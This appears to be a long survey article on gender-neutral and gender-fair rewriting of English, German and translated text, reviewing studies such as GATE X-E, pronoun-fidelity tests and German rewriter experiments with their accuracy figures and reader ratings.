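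Whether replacing "he" or "she" with "they" counts as harm depends on the person. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) accept neutral pronouns as correct in their test, but note that using them for someone who has asked for "he" or "she" may be misgendering, and that transgender people recognize this as a slight.

Replacing the pronoun doesn't remove stereotypes from the rest of the sentence. "She's good at maths for a cheerleader" becomes "They're good at maths for a cheerleader", which is still an insult. Neither 2021 study asked readers what gender they pictured after the rewrite. Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggest that neutral rewriting could help remove bias from training data, but they left testing this to future work.

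### How newer models write "they"

Language models seldom write "they" for people of unknown gender, which makes rewriters more useful. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) had 22 models continue sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" and counted the pronouns. "They" rarely made up more than 30% of the pronouns after a sentence about a trait or hobby, or more than 10% after one about an occupation.

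In the occupation sentences, Claude 4 Sonnet defaulted to "she", writing it 72% of the time, compared with 26% for "he" and 2% for "they", although half the occupations on the list were male-dominated. Shan and colleagues see this as overcorrection. A rewriter that changed "she" to "they" would change most of these sentences.

Models do much better when the text tells them which pronoun to use. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) told five models a person's pronouns and then gave them a sentence with a gap to fill. When the pronoun was "they", GPT-4o filled the gap correctly 98.2% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.1%. In the original version of the test, which used models from 2023 and earlier, the figure was 31.0%.

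Qwen-Turbo, a smaller model, handled "they" worse than "he" or "she", scoring 64.4% for "they" and 88.8% for each of the others. DeepSeek-V3 scored 24.0% for "they", but it also scored only 21.0% for "he", and its score for "they" rose to 99.7% with a few examples. It seems to have misunderstood the task, so its low score is weak evidence of a problem with singular "they".

Filling in a missing pronoun is also easier than writing a paragraph. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam et al., 2025) compared tests that measure the probability of each pronoun with tests that let the model write freely, and the two gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases. People who checked 2,400 generated texts found some problems that a pronoun count misses, such as gendered nouns the model had added.

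The task is harder when the text mentions more than one person. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models kept using the pronoun with which a person was introduced. One intervening sentence about somebody else with a different pronoun cut accuracy by 34 percentage points on average, though the models tested are now old. People make almost no mistakes on this task.

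In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of somewhat newer open models to find out why this happens. Suppose a text calls a technician "they", then calls a customer "she", then returns to the technician. A model might write "they" because it has linked that pronoun to the technician, "she" because that was the last pronoun it read, or "he" because of a stereotype about technicians.

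To test these explanations, the researchers copied part of a model's internal state from one text to another and checked whether its choice of pronoun changed as each explanation predicted. They found evidence of all three influences, and a combination of them accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices. So the association between technicians and men can still affect the answer after "they" has appeared in the text. This is a problem for local rewrites because a model that later processes the neutral text may put the gender back.

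In April 2025, Kotek and colleagues at Apple saw this happen when they had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash turn 640 short texts into news reports or humorous pieces. When the original used "he" or "she", the models gave the person the wrong gender less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she", following the gender stereotype if the occupation or name had one.

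The models sometimes mistook singular "they" for a plural. In one text, "They came pretty quickly" referred to a single roofer, but Gemini wrote "These guys". In another, "Mr. Jackson next door", whom the writer called "they", became "the Jacksons". Together with several other kinds of unplanned error, such mistakes affected only 2.2% of the data.

Grammar checkers can also undo a neutral rewrite. Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant, reports that the correction systems it tested in 2023 scored 6% to 9% lower on text with many examples of singular "they". Some corrections change "they" to "he" or treat it as a plural. The underlying study, *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023), by Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin, created extra training sentences with singular "they" by replacing pronouns, but only where its program could find the singular noun or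 name that the pronoun referred to. Training on these sentences reduced one system's score gap from about 5.9% to 1.4%.

### How well current models understand "they"

The most recent test of understanding, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), asked models and people whether "they" in 174 Reddit comments referred to several people, an unspecified person (as in "if a customer calls, tell them I'm out") or one particular person. The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, got 94.5% right. A majority vote among 48 human annotators got 86.2% right. Only one of the 73 human participants scored higher than the model, with 95.7% on a smaller set of comments.

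Kimi K3 made no mistakes when "they" was plural and did worst when it meant one particular person. A rewriter creates that meaning when it changes "she" to "they" in a sentence about somebody's colleague. Human annotators had no such difficulty with that meaning but made more mistakes when "they" meant an unspecified person, partly because the instructions classed "everyone" as plural and many annotators disagreed.

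Most uses of "they" in everyday text are plural, so Hartmann estimates that the model would be right 98.6% of the time on such text. Text from a rewriter would contain far more singular uses, and the model would probably be less accurate on it. Hartmann also left out comments where the meaning of "they" couldn't be determined, so a sentence like "They gave them their umbrella" would not have qualified for the test.

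## Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian: rewrites that must check the original sentence

A rewriter editing a translation can sometimes ignore the original sentence. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) lists ten short Hungarian sentences that Google Translate put into English in June 2023. "Ő okos" became "He is clever" and "Ő szép" became "She is beautiful". The translations also used "she" for the person raising a child and "he" for the person making a lot of money. Neither the pronoun "ő" nor anything else in these sentences indicates gender, so a rewriter can safely change every "he" and "she" without reading the Hungarian.

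Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian have gender-neutral pronouns, but they also have nouns that specify a gender, such as the words for "sister" and "father". A rewriter that changes the English versions of those nouns, or the pronouns that refer to them, makes a correct translation wrong.

### Two Turkish sentences with the same translation

Rarrick and colleagues use two Turkish sentences to show the problem. The word "kardeş" means a sibling of either gender, and "kız kardeş" means a sister. "Kardeşine ziyarete gelip gelmeyeceğini sordu" and "Kız kardeşine ziyarete gelip gelmeyeceğini sordu" can both be translated into English as "He asked his sister if she would visit".

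If the original has "kardeş", both genders in the translation are guesses. The person asking could be "he", "she" or "they", and the person asked could be a brother, a sister or a sibling, which gives nine valid versions. If the original has "kız kardeş", only the gender of the person asking is open, so there are three. The rewrite has to keep "sister" and the "she" that refers to her.

In a translation from Turkish, "sister" may stand for "kız kardeş", which means "sister", or for "kardeş", which means a sibling of either gender. A rewriter that reads only the English can't distinguish the two, however good its grammar, because the missing information is in the Turkish. If it changes "sister" to "brother", it mistranslates "kız kardeş", but if it always leaves "sister" alone, it keeps a gender that the translator invented for "kardeş".

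Rarrick and colleagues want the user to see three versions side by side, with everyone of unknown gender feminine, masculine or neutral:

| Version | From "kardeş" | From "kız kardeş" |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | She asked her sister if she would visit. | She asked her sister if she would visit. |
| Masculine | He asked his brother if he would visit. | He asked his sister if she would visit. |
| Neutral | They asked their sibling if they would visit. | They asked their sister if she would visit. |

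For "kardeş", this leaves out six of the nine valid versions, including the one in which a man asks his sister.

The rewriter also has to work out who each pronoun refers to. The Turkish for "His father left him the car in his will" doesn't specify whether the father left the car to a son or a daughter. The feminine version is "Her father left her the car in his will", so the first "his" changes and the second stays. Which nouns specify gender also varies by language. Turkish has separate words for mother and father, but "yeğen" covers both niece and nephew.

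A translation may refer to people only by pronouns even when the original uses gendered nouns. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023) gives a Turkish sentence meaning "The man plays the piano while the woman watches TV". If the reader already knows the couple, a translator may reasonably write "He plays piano while she watches TV". Swapping those pronouns would contradict the Turkish. Such cases are rare, but any rewriter for these languages, including Google's, needs a way to catch them.

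### The GATE X-E test set

Rarrick and colleagues built GATE X-E to test whether a rewriter handles these cases. They took real sentences from sources including parliamentary debates, TED talks, film subtitles and Wikipedia, and kept sentence pairs whose English side contained at least one of 79 gendered words. Native speakers of each source language, all with advanced degrees in linguistics or a related field, then chose suitable sentences and wrote feminine, masculine and neutral versions. If a sentence had two people of unknown gender, they wrote every combination. A second annotator agreed with the first 95% of the time, and the two resolved the rest by discussion.

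The set has 1,259 sentences for Persian, 1,308 for Hungarian, 1,429 for Turkish and 1,832 for Finnish. In 20% to 27% of them, the original gives the gender of everyone whose gender appears in the English, so the rewriter should change nothing. About 250 sentences per language mention one person whose gender is given and another whose gender is unspecified.

Two of the team's decisions affect the scores. The annotators wrote no neutral version where English lacks a common neutral word, as with "niece" and "nephew" ("nibling" is rare), so the neutral scores leave out some of the hardest nouns. The team also treated personal names as not indicating gender. Beyza is usually a woman's name, but for a Turkish sentence about Beyza's dinner, the test requires both "his dinner" and "her dinner". That is defensible, since a name doesn't prove anyone's gender, though many Turkish readers would find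 "his dinner" odd.

### A rewriter that reads both texts

Rarrick and colleagues' own rewriter is GPT-4 with a long prompt. It receives the original sentence and the English translation, and writes out its reasoning in five steps:

1. List each person in the translation and the English words that give that person's gender.
2. Find the words in the original that refer to the same person.
3. Decide whether any of those words gives a gender.
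4. Pick out the people whose gender appears only in the English.
5. Write neutral, feminine and masculine versions, changing only the words for those people.

One worked example in the prompt is "Amcası kendi kendine konuşuyor", translated as "His uncle talks to himself". "Amca" means an uncle, so "uncle" and "himself" stay. The Turkish doesn't give the gender of the niece or nephew, so "his" can change, and the feminine version is "Her uncle talks to himself". If nobody's gender is ambiguous in the original sentence, GPT-4 should reply "None", and the translation stays as it is.

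The prompt is long because, in early trials with simpler prompts, GPT-4 often made wrong assumptions about whose gender the two texts specified. More explicit instructions made this less frequent. The final prompt includes a reminder that men can have husbands and women can have wives. Without it, a model might treat the word "wife" as evidence that the woman's spouse is a man.

### Accuracy

The team counted a rewrite as correct only if it matched the annotators' version exactly. The table shows the range of scores for each language. "One gender" means that the translation before the rewrite used the same gender for everyone whose gender was unknown, and "mixed" means that it used the feminine for one and the masculine for another.

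| Original language | Only pronouns, one gender | Gendered nouns, one gender | Gendered nouns, mixed | No change needed: feminine and masculine outputs | No change needed: neutral output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96–99% | 59–63% | 45–80% | 87% | 80% |
| Finnish | 97–98% | 53–75% | 34–68% | 89% | 88% |
| Hungarian | 96–99% | 61–76% | 56–86% | 84% | 84% |
| Persian | 98–99% | 54–68% | 58–81% | 54% | 53% |

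When only pronouns indicate gender, GPT-4 rarely makes a mistake. Accuracy falls slightly, to between 92% and 98%, when the translation has one "he" and one "she", partly because those sentences tend to be longer. For Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian, GPT-4 was up to five percentage points more accurate at turning these mixed sentences into the masculine version than the feminine one. Rarrick and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 slightly prefers masculine wording, so the rewriter may have some of the bias it is meant to remove.

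Gendered nouns lower accuracy to between 50% and 80% in most cases. How often users would see these errors depends on the text. Even in GATE X-E, which was built from sentences with gendered words, most people of unknown gender appear only as pronouns.

### Changing people whose gender is given

The most worrying figure in the table is for Persian, where GPT-4 altered nearly half of the translations that needed no change. Rarrick and colleagues don't explain why the result was so much worse for Persian than for the other languages.

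A typical error was to rewrite "the man has something under his coat" as "the man has something under their coat". The original specifies a man, and GPT-4 kept the noun but neutralised the pronoun that refers to him. The result is grammatical, but most readers would think the coat is somebody else's.

When the team accepted this kind of rewrite as correct, neutral accuracy rose to 91% for Persian, 92% for Turkish and 95% for Finnish and Hungarian. About four fifths of the Persian failures were therefore of this type. The stricter figure is the better guide to quality, because "their coat" changes the meaning of the original.

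The feminine and masculine outputs had a similar problem. In the Turkish sentences that needed no change, all 57 errors in these outputs were wrongly changed pronouns, which could produce a sentence like "the man has something under her coat". Of the 58 errors in the neutral outputs, 38 were changed pronouns and 20 were changed nouns, such as "man" changed to "person" although the Turkish specified a man.

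For Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, GPT-4 almost always changed these sentences unless it replied "None". An improvement would therefore have to come mainly from the earlier steps, in which the model compares the two texts and decides whether somebody's gender is open.

### Missed nouns in Turkish

The team could do a detailed error check only for Turkish. An annotator reviewed the outputs that didn't match and found 38 errors in sentences with only pronouns, compared with 808 in sentences that had gendered nouns and needed a change.

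Of the errors with gendered nouns, missed nouns made up 56% in the feminine and masculine outputs and 52% in the neutral ones. Missed pronouns made up about another 38%, and unnecessary changes less than 10%. The typical error with "kardeş" would therefore be leaving "sister" in a version that should have "brother" or "sibling".

"His" and "her" before a noun were by far the most common missed pronouns. Turkish can express possession with an ending on the noun instead of a separate word, so GPT-4 may have found nothing in the original to match the English "his".

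When a rewriter misses a noun, surface bias remains but the translation gets no worse, whereas an unnecessary change damages a correct translation. Exact match scores both errors as zero, so a developer who chooses a rewriter by overall accuracy could pick one that does more harm.

### What exact match gets wrong

Rarrick and colleagues chose exact match because a correct rewrite often differs from the original translation in only one or two words. If a rewriter wrongly leaves "sister" in a 25-word sentence, the word error rate (WER) is just 4%, even though "sister" may be the only word it needed to change.

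The test accepts only one rewrite of each sentence, even when several are good. This partly explains the lowest score in the table, 34% for turning mixed Finnish translations into feminine ones. Many of those sentences come from the European Parliament and contain titles. GPT-4 wrote "Ms. Müller" where the reference had "Mrs. Müller", and "Mrs. President" where it had "Madam President". In the neutral versions it wrote "Chairperson" or "Honorable President" instead of "Honored President". "Ms. Müller" is surely acceptable, and arguably better, since it doesn't guess whether she is married, but "Mrs. President" is not normal English. The true accuracy is therefore higher than 34%, but nobody has counted how many of the mismatches were good rewrites.

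*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) also requires an exact match, but reports both precision and recall. Precision is the share of attempted rewrites that are correct, and recall is the share of all test sentences that the system rewrites correctly. A system that attempts 80 out of 100 sentences and gets 72 right has a precision of 90% and a recall of 72%. Reporting both distinguishes a system that attempts few rewrites but gets most of them right from one that attempts many and gets more of them wrong. The exact-match requirement still gives no credit for a good rewrite that isn't in the reference.

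### GPT-3.5 without the original

GPT-4 was expensive to run, so Rarrick and colleagues also tried the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo on the sentences where only pronouns indicate gender. They gave it the English translation but not the original sentence. The model wrote only the neutral version, and a simple program then used that to produce the feminine and masculine versions.

The neutral version helps because English neutral pronouns are less ambiguous than gendered ones. In "The teacher compared my poem with one of his", the word "his" alone doesn't determine whether the feminine form should be "her" or "hers". If GPT-3.5 has written "theirs" there, the feminine form is "hers". The program used the neutral version only for "his" and "her", so most mistakes elsewhere in it did no harm. Between 98.4% and 99.5% of the feminine and masculine versions were exactly right.

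The neutral versions themselves were less reliable. Even with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 had a higher WER than Sun and colleagues' rules for Persian (1.01%), Hungarian (1.20%) and Finnish (1.54%). Its WER was lower than the rules' only for Turkish (0.44%).

GPT-3.5 failed on fewer sentences than the rules did, but its failures were larger. For "He has no capacity to be a teacher", it replied "none", as if there were nothing to change. Scored as a rewrite, that reply needs one substitution and seven insertions to match the eight-word reference, "They have no capacity to be a teacher", so the WER for that sentence is 100%.

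Of its 54 errors on the Finnish set with examples in the prompt, 22 were replies like this and 32 were changes unrelated to gender. Rarrick and colleagues blame the length of the Finnish sentences, which gave the model more text to change. Some of the unrelated changes in the four languages were harmless, such as changing "had got injured" to "had gotten injured". Others changed the meaning, as when "the critical tone your House has adopted" became "the critical tone their House has adopted".

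### What newer models change

GPT-3.5 and the version of GPT-4 used in these tests are long out of date. The more recent studies test translation rather than rewriting, and those of the newest models test translation into languages other than English. They still give some idea of whether a current model would recognise a gender that the original sentence indicates and avoid inventing one.

In a 2025 paper, Zahraei and Emami tested translation into English with a June 2023 version of GPT-4. It chose the right pronoun in 89% of sentences where the context made the gender clear, compared with 55% for Google Translate. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about 1% of the remaining sentences, which called for a neutral pronoun. That figure may understate how often GPT-4 avoided guessing a gender. Zahraei and Emami counted "one" as the correct answer because "they" can also be plural,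 but a translation with "they" would also have avoided a guess.

Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal (2024), in *Gender Bias and Contextual Sensitivity in Machine Translation*, compared Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and Gemini on Turkish sentences that leave out the subject pronoun. All four showed gender bias in their English translations, but ChatGPT and Gemini did better when the context was clear.

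The newest evidence comes from Xu, Mendes and Hsu, who tested eight systems on translation from Chinese into Portuguese (*4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, European Association for Machine Translation, 2026). In complex sentences where a written "she" came after the occupation it referred to, Google Translate used a feminine form 28.9% of the time and DeepL 24.4%. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 did so at least 97.8% of the time. But Llama 3.3, an older open model, was on average 26 percentage points more accurate for masculine pronouns than for feminine ones.

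Linking "she" to the right person is much the same skill that GPT-4 lacked when it wrote "their coat", so a rewriter built on one of the stronger models would probably damage fewer correct translations. But when the Chinese text didn't specify gender, the systems still used a masculine form in 78% to 93% of cases. Murillo and colleagues found the same preference in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 translations from Basque into Spanish and French. These rates may not apply to translations into English, because "they" makes neutrality easier. Still, the results suggest that better models haven't made rewriters unnecessary.

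Albayrak reports a less encouraging result in the same EAMT volume. The study added "woman" or "man" to Turkish sentences about occupations and translated them into German and Spanish with GPT-4o, DeepL and Google Translate in mid-2025. When the added word went against the stereotype for the occupation, the translation still followed the stereotype in about half of cases. But this test is harder than translating "kız kardeş", because the system has to infer, for example, that the woman is the developer in "The developer argued with the designer because the woman didn't like the design". Albayrak could also determine the gender of the occupation in only about 57% of the translations.

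None of these tests shows how a 2026 model would score on GATE X-E, and a better score would not settle which versions to show. Měchura, who developed the rewriter Fairslator, plans to let the user decide. Fairslator's new version will compare the original with the translation, work out which words refer to the same person, and ask about anyone whose gender the translator has assumed. Two questions would be enough to choose among all nine versions for "kardeş", and one would be enough for "kız kardeş". The current version only handles translations from English into German, French, Czech and Irish, so it does not yet support Turkish.

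## German: rewriting nouns, articles and pronouns together

In German, changing one noun usually means changing the words around it too. In *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023) compare English and German using the sentence "The policemen search for a capable leader". An English rewriter only has to change "policemen" to "police officers". The German sentence is "Die Polizisten suchen einen fähigen Leiter", and its gender-inclusive version is "Die Polizist\*innen suchen eine\*n fähige\*n Leiter\*in".

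Four of the six German words change. Both nouns get an asterisk and a feminine ending. The article "einen" (a) and the adjective "fähigen" (capable) are masculine, so they become "eine\*n" and "fähige\*n", which combine the feminine and masculine forms. "Die" (the) stays because German plural articles are the same for every gender. If the next sentence uses "er" (he) for the leader, it has to become "er\*sie". A rewriter that changed only the nouns would write "einen fähigen Leiter\*in", with a masculine article and adjective before an inclusive noun.

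The rewriter also has to work out whether "Leiter" means a leader or a ladder. Only the verb distinguishes "Die Leiter stehen im Flur" (the leaders are standing in the hall) from "Die Leiter steht im Flur" (the ladder is standing in the hall). A program that looked up "Leiter" in a word list and always wrote "Leiter\*in" would add the gender-inclusive ending even when the word meant a ladder. According to Amrhein and colleagues, an earlier Spanish rewriter, which followed the same approach as the English NeuTral Rewriter, could not tell people from objects.

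### Many forms and no standard

A German writer who wants to avoid the masculine generic "Studenten" (students) has many alternatives:

| Form | Example | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Studentinnen und Studenten | Women and men |
| Capital I | StudentInnen | Women and men |
| Slash | Student/innen | Women and men |
| Underscore | Student\_innen | All genders |
| Colon | Student:innen | All genders |
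| Asterisk | Student\*innen | All genders |
| Participle | Studierende ("those who are studying") | Everyone, with gender unmarked |
| New ending | Studens | All genders |

Amrhein and colleagues list the first seven, and the last comes from *Glitter* (Pranav, Hackenbuchner and colleagues, 2025), a set of test passages for translation into German. Writers can also leave the people out, for example by changing "among the villagers" to "in the village". German speakers are still debating which form to use, and no standard has emerged.

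This makes it harder to score a rewriter. If the reference has "Student\*innen", an output with "Student:innen" counts as an error, although many readers would accept either.

The forms also differ in how much grammar they involve. "Studierende" is neutral only in the plural, where the article doesn't show gender, so a rewriter can avoid some agreement problems by moving a sentence into the plural. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) includes instructions for language models to prefer neutral words, such as those ending in "-kraft" or "-personal", and to use plurals for general statements. The instructions allow the asterisk only where no neutral word exists and the user has already used one. They reduce the risk of mismatched articles but require more rewording than changing endings does.

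### Making training data with a biased translator

The English rewriters of 2021 learned from ordinary sentences paired with gender-neutral versions that a rule-based program had produced. For German, such a program would have to get every article and adjective right and recognise when "Leiter" means "ladder" rather than "leader". Any mistakes it made would end up in the sentences the network learns to write.

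Amrhein and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They started with sentences in which people had already used gender-fair forms, and made artificial masculine versions of them:

1. They searched a large collection of web pages for German sentences with gender-fair forms. Simple search patterns were enough, such as a run of letters followed by "\*innen".
2. They had a translation model put each sentence into English and another put it back into German. English nouns seldom show gender, so the second model had to choose one. In a sample of 100 sentences, about 90% of the gender-fair forms came back as masculine generics.
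3. They copied the masculine words into the original sentence, replacing the gender-fair ones.
4. They trained a network to turn the masculine version back into the original.

The third step is necessary because translating a sentence twice changes more than the gender. One original sentence began "Denn jede Begegnung mit einem\*r Schüler\*in ist anders" (For every encounter with a student is different) and added that the families differ too. After both translations, it read "weil jede Begegnung mit einem Schüler anders ist, sind auch die Familien anders". The student is now masculine, as intended, but the word order has also changed, and the meaning has changed slightly.

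A program therefore matched each gender-fair word in the original with the most similar word in the retranslated sentence. It replaced "einem\*r" with "einem" and "Schüler\*in" with "Schüler", and kept the rest of the original sentence. If it couldn't match every gender-fair word, the team used the whole retranslated sentence. The matching sometimes produced bad grammar, but only in the network's input. The network learned to write the original gender-fair sentences, which mostly came from real authors.

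The problem of mistaking "Leiter" (ladder) for "Leiter" (leader) largely disappears, because "Leiter\*in" can only mean a person. In the training data, "Leiter" becomes "Leiter\*in" in sentences about people, and 30% of the data was sentences that need no change.

This produced 8.8 million sentence pairs, but the inputs contained few singular or feminine nouns. To get more singular nouns, the team gave a German language model openings such as "Ein\*e Leiter\*in" and collected the sentences it generated. To get more feminine nouns, they trained the English-to-German translator to follow a gender marker. They took existing translations containing pairs such as "Schülerinnen und Schüler" (female and male pupils) and made one version with only the feminine noun and one with only the masculine. When the retrained translator received the feminine marker, 36% of its forms were masculine.

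The method depends on the translator being biased, so it could in principle fail with newer, fairer systems. *Lost in translation* (Link, 2025) found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini translated gender-fair German into English and Italian more accurately than conventional translation systems did. But the masculine forms appear mainly in the translation back into German, where the bias is still strong. When the English left the gender open, two systems tested by Pranav and colleagues, the commercial Tower Vesuvius and the open EuroLLM 9B, translated 84% of the nouns as masculine. *Building Bridges* (2024) reports similar results for GPT-3.5, which made 188 of 215 plural nouns from European Parliament texts masculine and one gender-inclusive.

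### The reverse direction in English

Before turning to German, Amrhein and colleagues tested the reverse direction on English, using rules instead of translation. They took five million passages containing words such as "they" and "firefighter" and had a program replace those words with "he", "she" or "fireman". A network then learned to undo these changes.

The new network had a word error rate (WER) of 0.43% on Sun and colleagues' test sentences, compared with 0.57% for the original system. It also did slightly better than the NeuTral network on the NeuTral team's three test sets, with 0.24% against 0.43% on subtitles, 0.40% against 0.75% on Reddit, and 0.04% against 0.09% on WinoBias+. NeuTral's error rates are higher here than in its own paper because Amrhein and colleagues removed grammar corrections unrelated to gender from the references. They are still low, which gives some support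 to results that Rarrick and colleagues could not reproduce.

The reversal probably explains little of this improvement. The team also built a system in the usual direction that combined the rules of both earlier systems, and it scored almost the same as the reverse system (0.42%, 0.30%, 0.46% and 0.05% on the four sets). The rules for English are already good, so there is little to gain from avoiding them. The experiment did show that training in reverse does not reduce accuracy.

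### Accuracy in German

For the German test, the team used 1,200 sentences from news articles of the 1990s, with equal numbers of masculine and feminine forms and of singular and plural ones. They compared their network with a rule-based rewriter that Diesner-Mayer and Seidel had published in 2022. The rule-based system uses several language-analysis programs and a database of word forms. The table gives the WER for each version:

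| Version | All | Feminine | Masculine | Plural | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.56% | 22.05% | 19.07% | 15.98% | 24.06% |
| Rule-based rewriter | 15.01% | 22.22% | 7.81% | 10.39% | 18.55% |
| Network, round-trip translation only | 17.95% | 19.76% | 16.13% | 11.04% | 23.22% |
| Network, with merging | 16.36% | 18.99% | 13.72% | 8.29% | 22.52% |
| Network, with merging and both kinds of extra data | 13.18% | 13.03% | 13.33% | 4.67% | 19.69% |

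The final network cut the initial word error rate (WER) by about 36%, and the rules cut it by about 27%. Both reductions are far smaller than the 90% or more that the English rewriters achieved. About one in eight words in the network's output still differed from the reference. On another 300 sentences without gendered words, both systems changed almost nothing, with a WER of 0.17%.

The rule-based rewriter failed on feminine forms because its rules don't cover them, and its few edits left those sentences slightly worse than before. On masculine forms, however, its WER was much lower than the network's. The overall result depends on the equal split between masculine and feminine forms, which Amrhein and colleagues chose even though masculine forms dominate the original articles. If the error rates stayed the same, the rules would have the lower overall WER when fewer than about 38% of the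 forms were feminine. That is probably true of most ordinary German text, so a publisher who mainly wants to replace masculine generics might do better with the rules.

The network removed 71% of the initial WER for plural forms but only 18% for singular ones, where articles, adjectives and pronouns also have to change. The rules removed slightly more for singular forms, 23%. Singular forms are also where a rewrite matters most. In *Reasoning About Gender*, Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026) summarize the psychological research, reporting that masculine nouns tend to make readers think of men and that readers are more likely to take plural forms as neutral than singular ones.

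Some of the changes the test requires are debatable. The singular sentences include real people whose gender the article gives, and the reference uses gender-inclusive forms for them too. Amrhein and colleagues argue that the input may have the wrong gender, for example if it was translated from a language with neutral pronouns. That is a good reason when the original is unavailable, but in a German news article about a woman, "er\*sie" removes correct information, just as "they" can in English.

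### What readers thought of the rewrites

To test whether such imperfect rewrites are useful, the team had 294 volunteers read six paragraphs from sources such as game instructions, a privacy policy and a package leaflet. Each paragraph had three versions: the original, the network's rewrite and a rewrite by one of the researchers. Participants saw one version of each paragraph, without being told which, and rated their agreement with "This text is gender-fair" from 1 to 5.

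The originals averaged 1.79, the network's rewrites 2.93 and the human rewrites 3.98. The network closed about half the gap between the originals and the human rewrites, and its average was just below the middle of the scale.

The averages for single paragraphs varied widely:

| Paragraph | Original | Network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rules for foresters | 2.25 | 2.97 | 4.21 |
| Privacy policy | 1.82 | 3.27 | 3.91 |
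| Game instructions | 1.27 | 1.86 | 4.03 |
| News article about Ezra Miller | 1.67 | 2.21 | 3.67 |
| Company blog on customer loyalty | 1.57 | 3.56 | 4.05 |
| Leaflet for a contraceptive pill | 2.18 | 3.71 | 4.01 |

The two lowest-rated rewrites are of the two paragraphs that originally had only singular masculine generics, which fits the WER results. In the game instructions, the network left "ein Spieler" (a player) masculine and elsewhere wrote "der nächste Spieler\*innen", which joins a masculine singular article to a plural noun. In the article about the actor Ezra Miller, who is non-binary, it changed one "er" (he) to "er\*sie" and left others unchanged. Even the better rewrites were incomplete. In the leaflet, "Anwenderinnen" (female users) became "Anwender\*innen", but the rewrite kept the masculine "Ihren Arzt" (your doctor).

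After the ratings, the participants responded to a general statement that they would prefer an error-free text that isn't gender-fair to one with errors in its gender-fair wording. Of the 294, 201 (68%) disagreed and 51 (17%) agreed. Amrhein and colleagues conclude that "users prefer errors over bias".

That conclusion is too broad for this sample. The team recruited through groups that oppose gender discrimination, including Zurich Pride, Transgender Network Switzerland and an association for gender-neutral German. Of the participants, 82 were non-binary and only 55 were men. The team chose these people because masculine text is most likely to exclude them, which makes their opinion important, but they are also the most likely to tolerate a clumsy asterisk. Even among them, 17% preferred the error-free masculine text, so the share among German speakers in general is probably much higher.

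Amrhein and colleagues acknowledge that the sample doesn't represent all German speakers, but see no problem because people who dislike gender-fair language can choose not to use a rewriter. People editing their own text do have that choice, but people reading a website or translation that has already been rewritten don't.

The ratings also measured only how gender-fair the texts seemed, and a paragraph full of asterisks can look gender-fair and still be hard to read. The statement about errors didn't refer to any particular errors. The invitation told volunteers that they would also rate how understandable the texts were, but the paper includes no such ratings. The study is good evidence that people who want gender-fair text notice and value even a partial rewrite. It is much less certain that they would accept errors like "der nächste Spieler\*innen" on every page.

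### When the reader is a classifier

Other programs also process rewritten text. A website might use one model to detect toxic comments and another to sort letters by topic, and these models were probably trained on little text with asterisks in the middle of words. To measure how rewriting affects such models, Waldis, Birrer and colleagues (2024), in *The Lou Dataset*, had people reword 600 German texts, drawn from political statements and social media comments, in four gender-fair ways each. A program then made two more versions of each text by replacing the asterisk with a colon or an underscore, which gave 3,600 new versions. The team ran 16 models on seven tasks, such as detecting hate speech or deciding whether a statement is for or against a proposal.

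The rewording changed 4.6% of the models' decisions on average. The highest rate was 10.9%, for toxicity detection in texts with the colon form. The team manually checked a subset of the texts and found that the correct answers had not changed, so a consistent model should have kept all of its decisions.

Rewriting changed the models' average F1 scores by between −1.0 and +4.0 points, depending on the task and the form. Inclusive forms raised the score in 17 of 20 comparisons, while neutral wording and a system of new endings, in which "der Arzt" (the doctor) becomes "de Arzte", raised it in only five of ten. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so older German tests remain usable for choosing between them. Even when the average score improves, a rewrite can still cause a filter to block an individual's comment.

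The models seem to have reacted to the characters more than to the meaning. The asterisk, colon and underscore versions differed only in that one character, yet their scores differed considerably. Decisions also changed more often when a model's initial confidence was low. Other small edits might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not include edits unrelated to gender for comparison. It therefore measures a side effect of rewriting and does not show whether the models became less biased.

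The dataset also indicates how difficult the task is for people. Eight native speakers did part of the rewording with the help of automatic suggestions, and a professional proofreader corrected 16.9% of their versions. The figure was 31% for the asterisk form in social media comments. Typical mistakes were "Studenten\*innen" instead of "Student\*innen" and "ein" where "ein\*e" was needed. The speakers also rewrote words for people whose gender was known, such as "Präsident" for Donald Trump. Waldis and colleagues count this as an error, whereas the news test of Amrhein and colleagues requires such changes.

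### What language models do with German

Today a developer would probably use a general language model for the rewriting. The recent studies test translation into German instead, but both tasks require the model to determine when to use a gender-fair form and how to make the rest of the sentence match.

Pranav and colleagues tested the first with 909 English passages of about four sentences each. The context makes the gender of the people concerned clear in some passages but not in others. One passage about Aretha Franklin, for example, mentions "musicians like her" and then "these women in music", so the correct German for "musicians" is "Musikerinnen", the feminine form.

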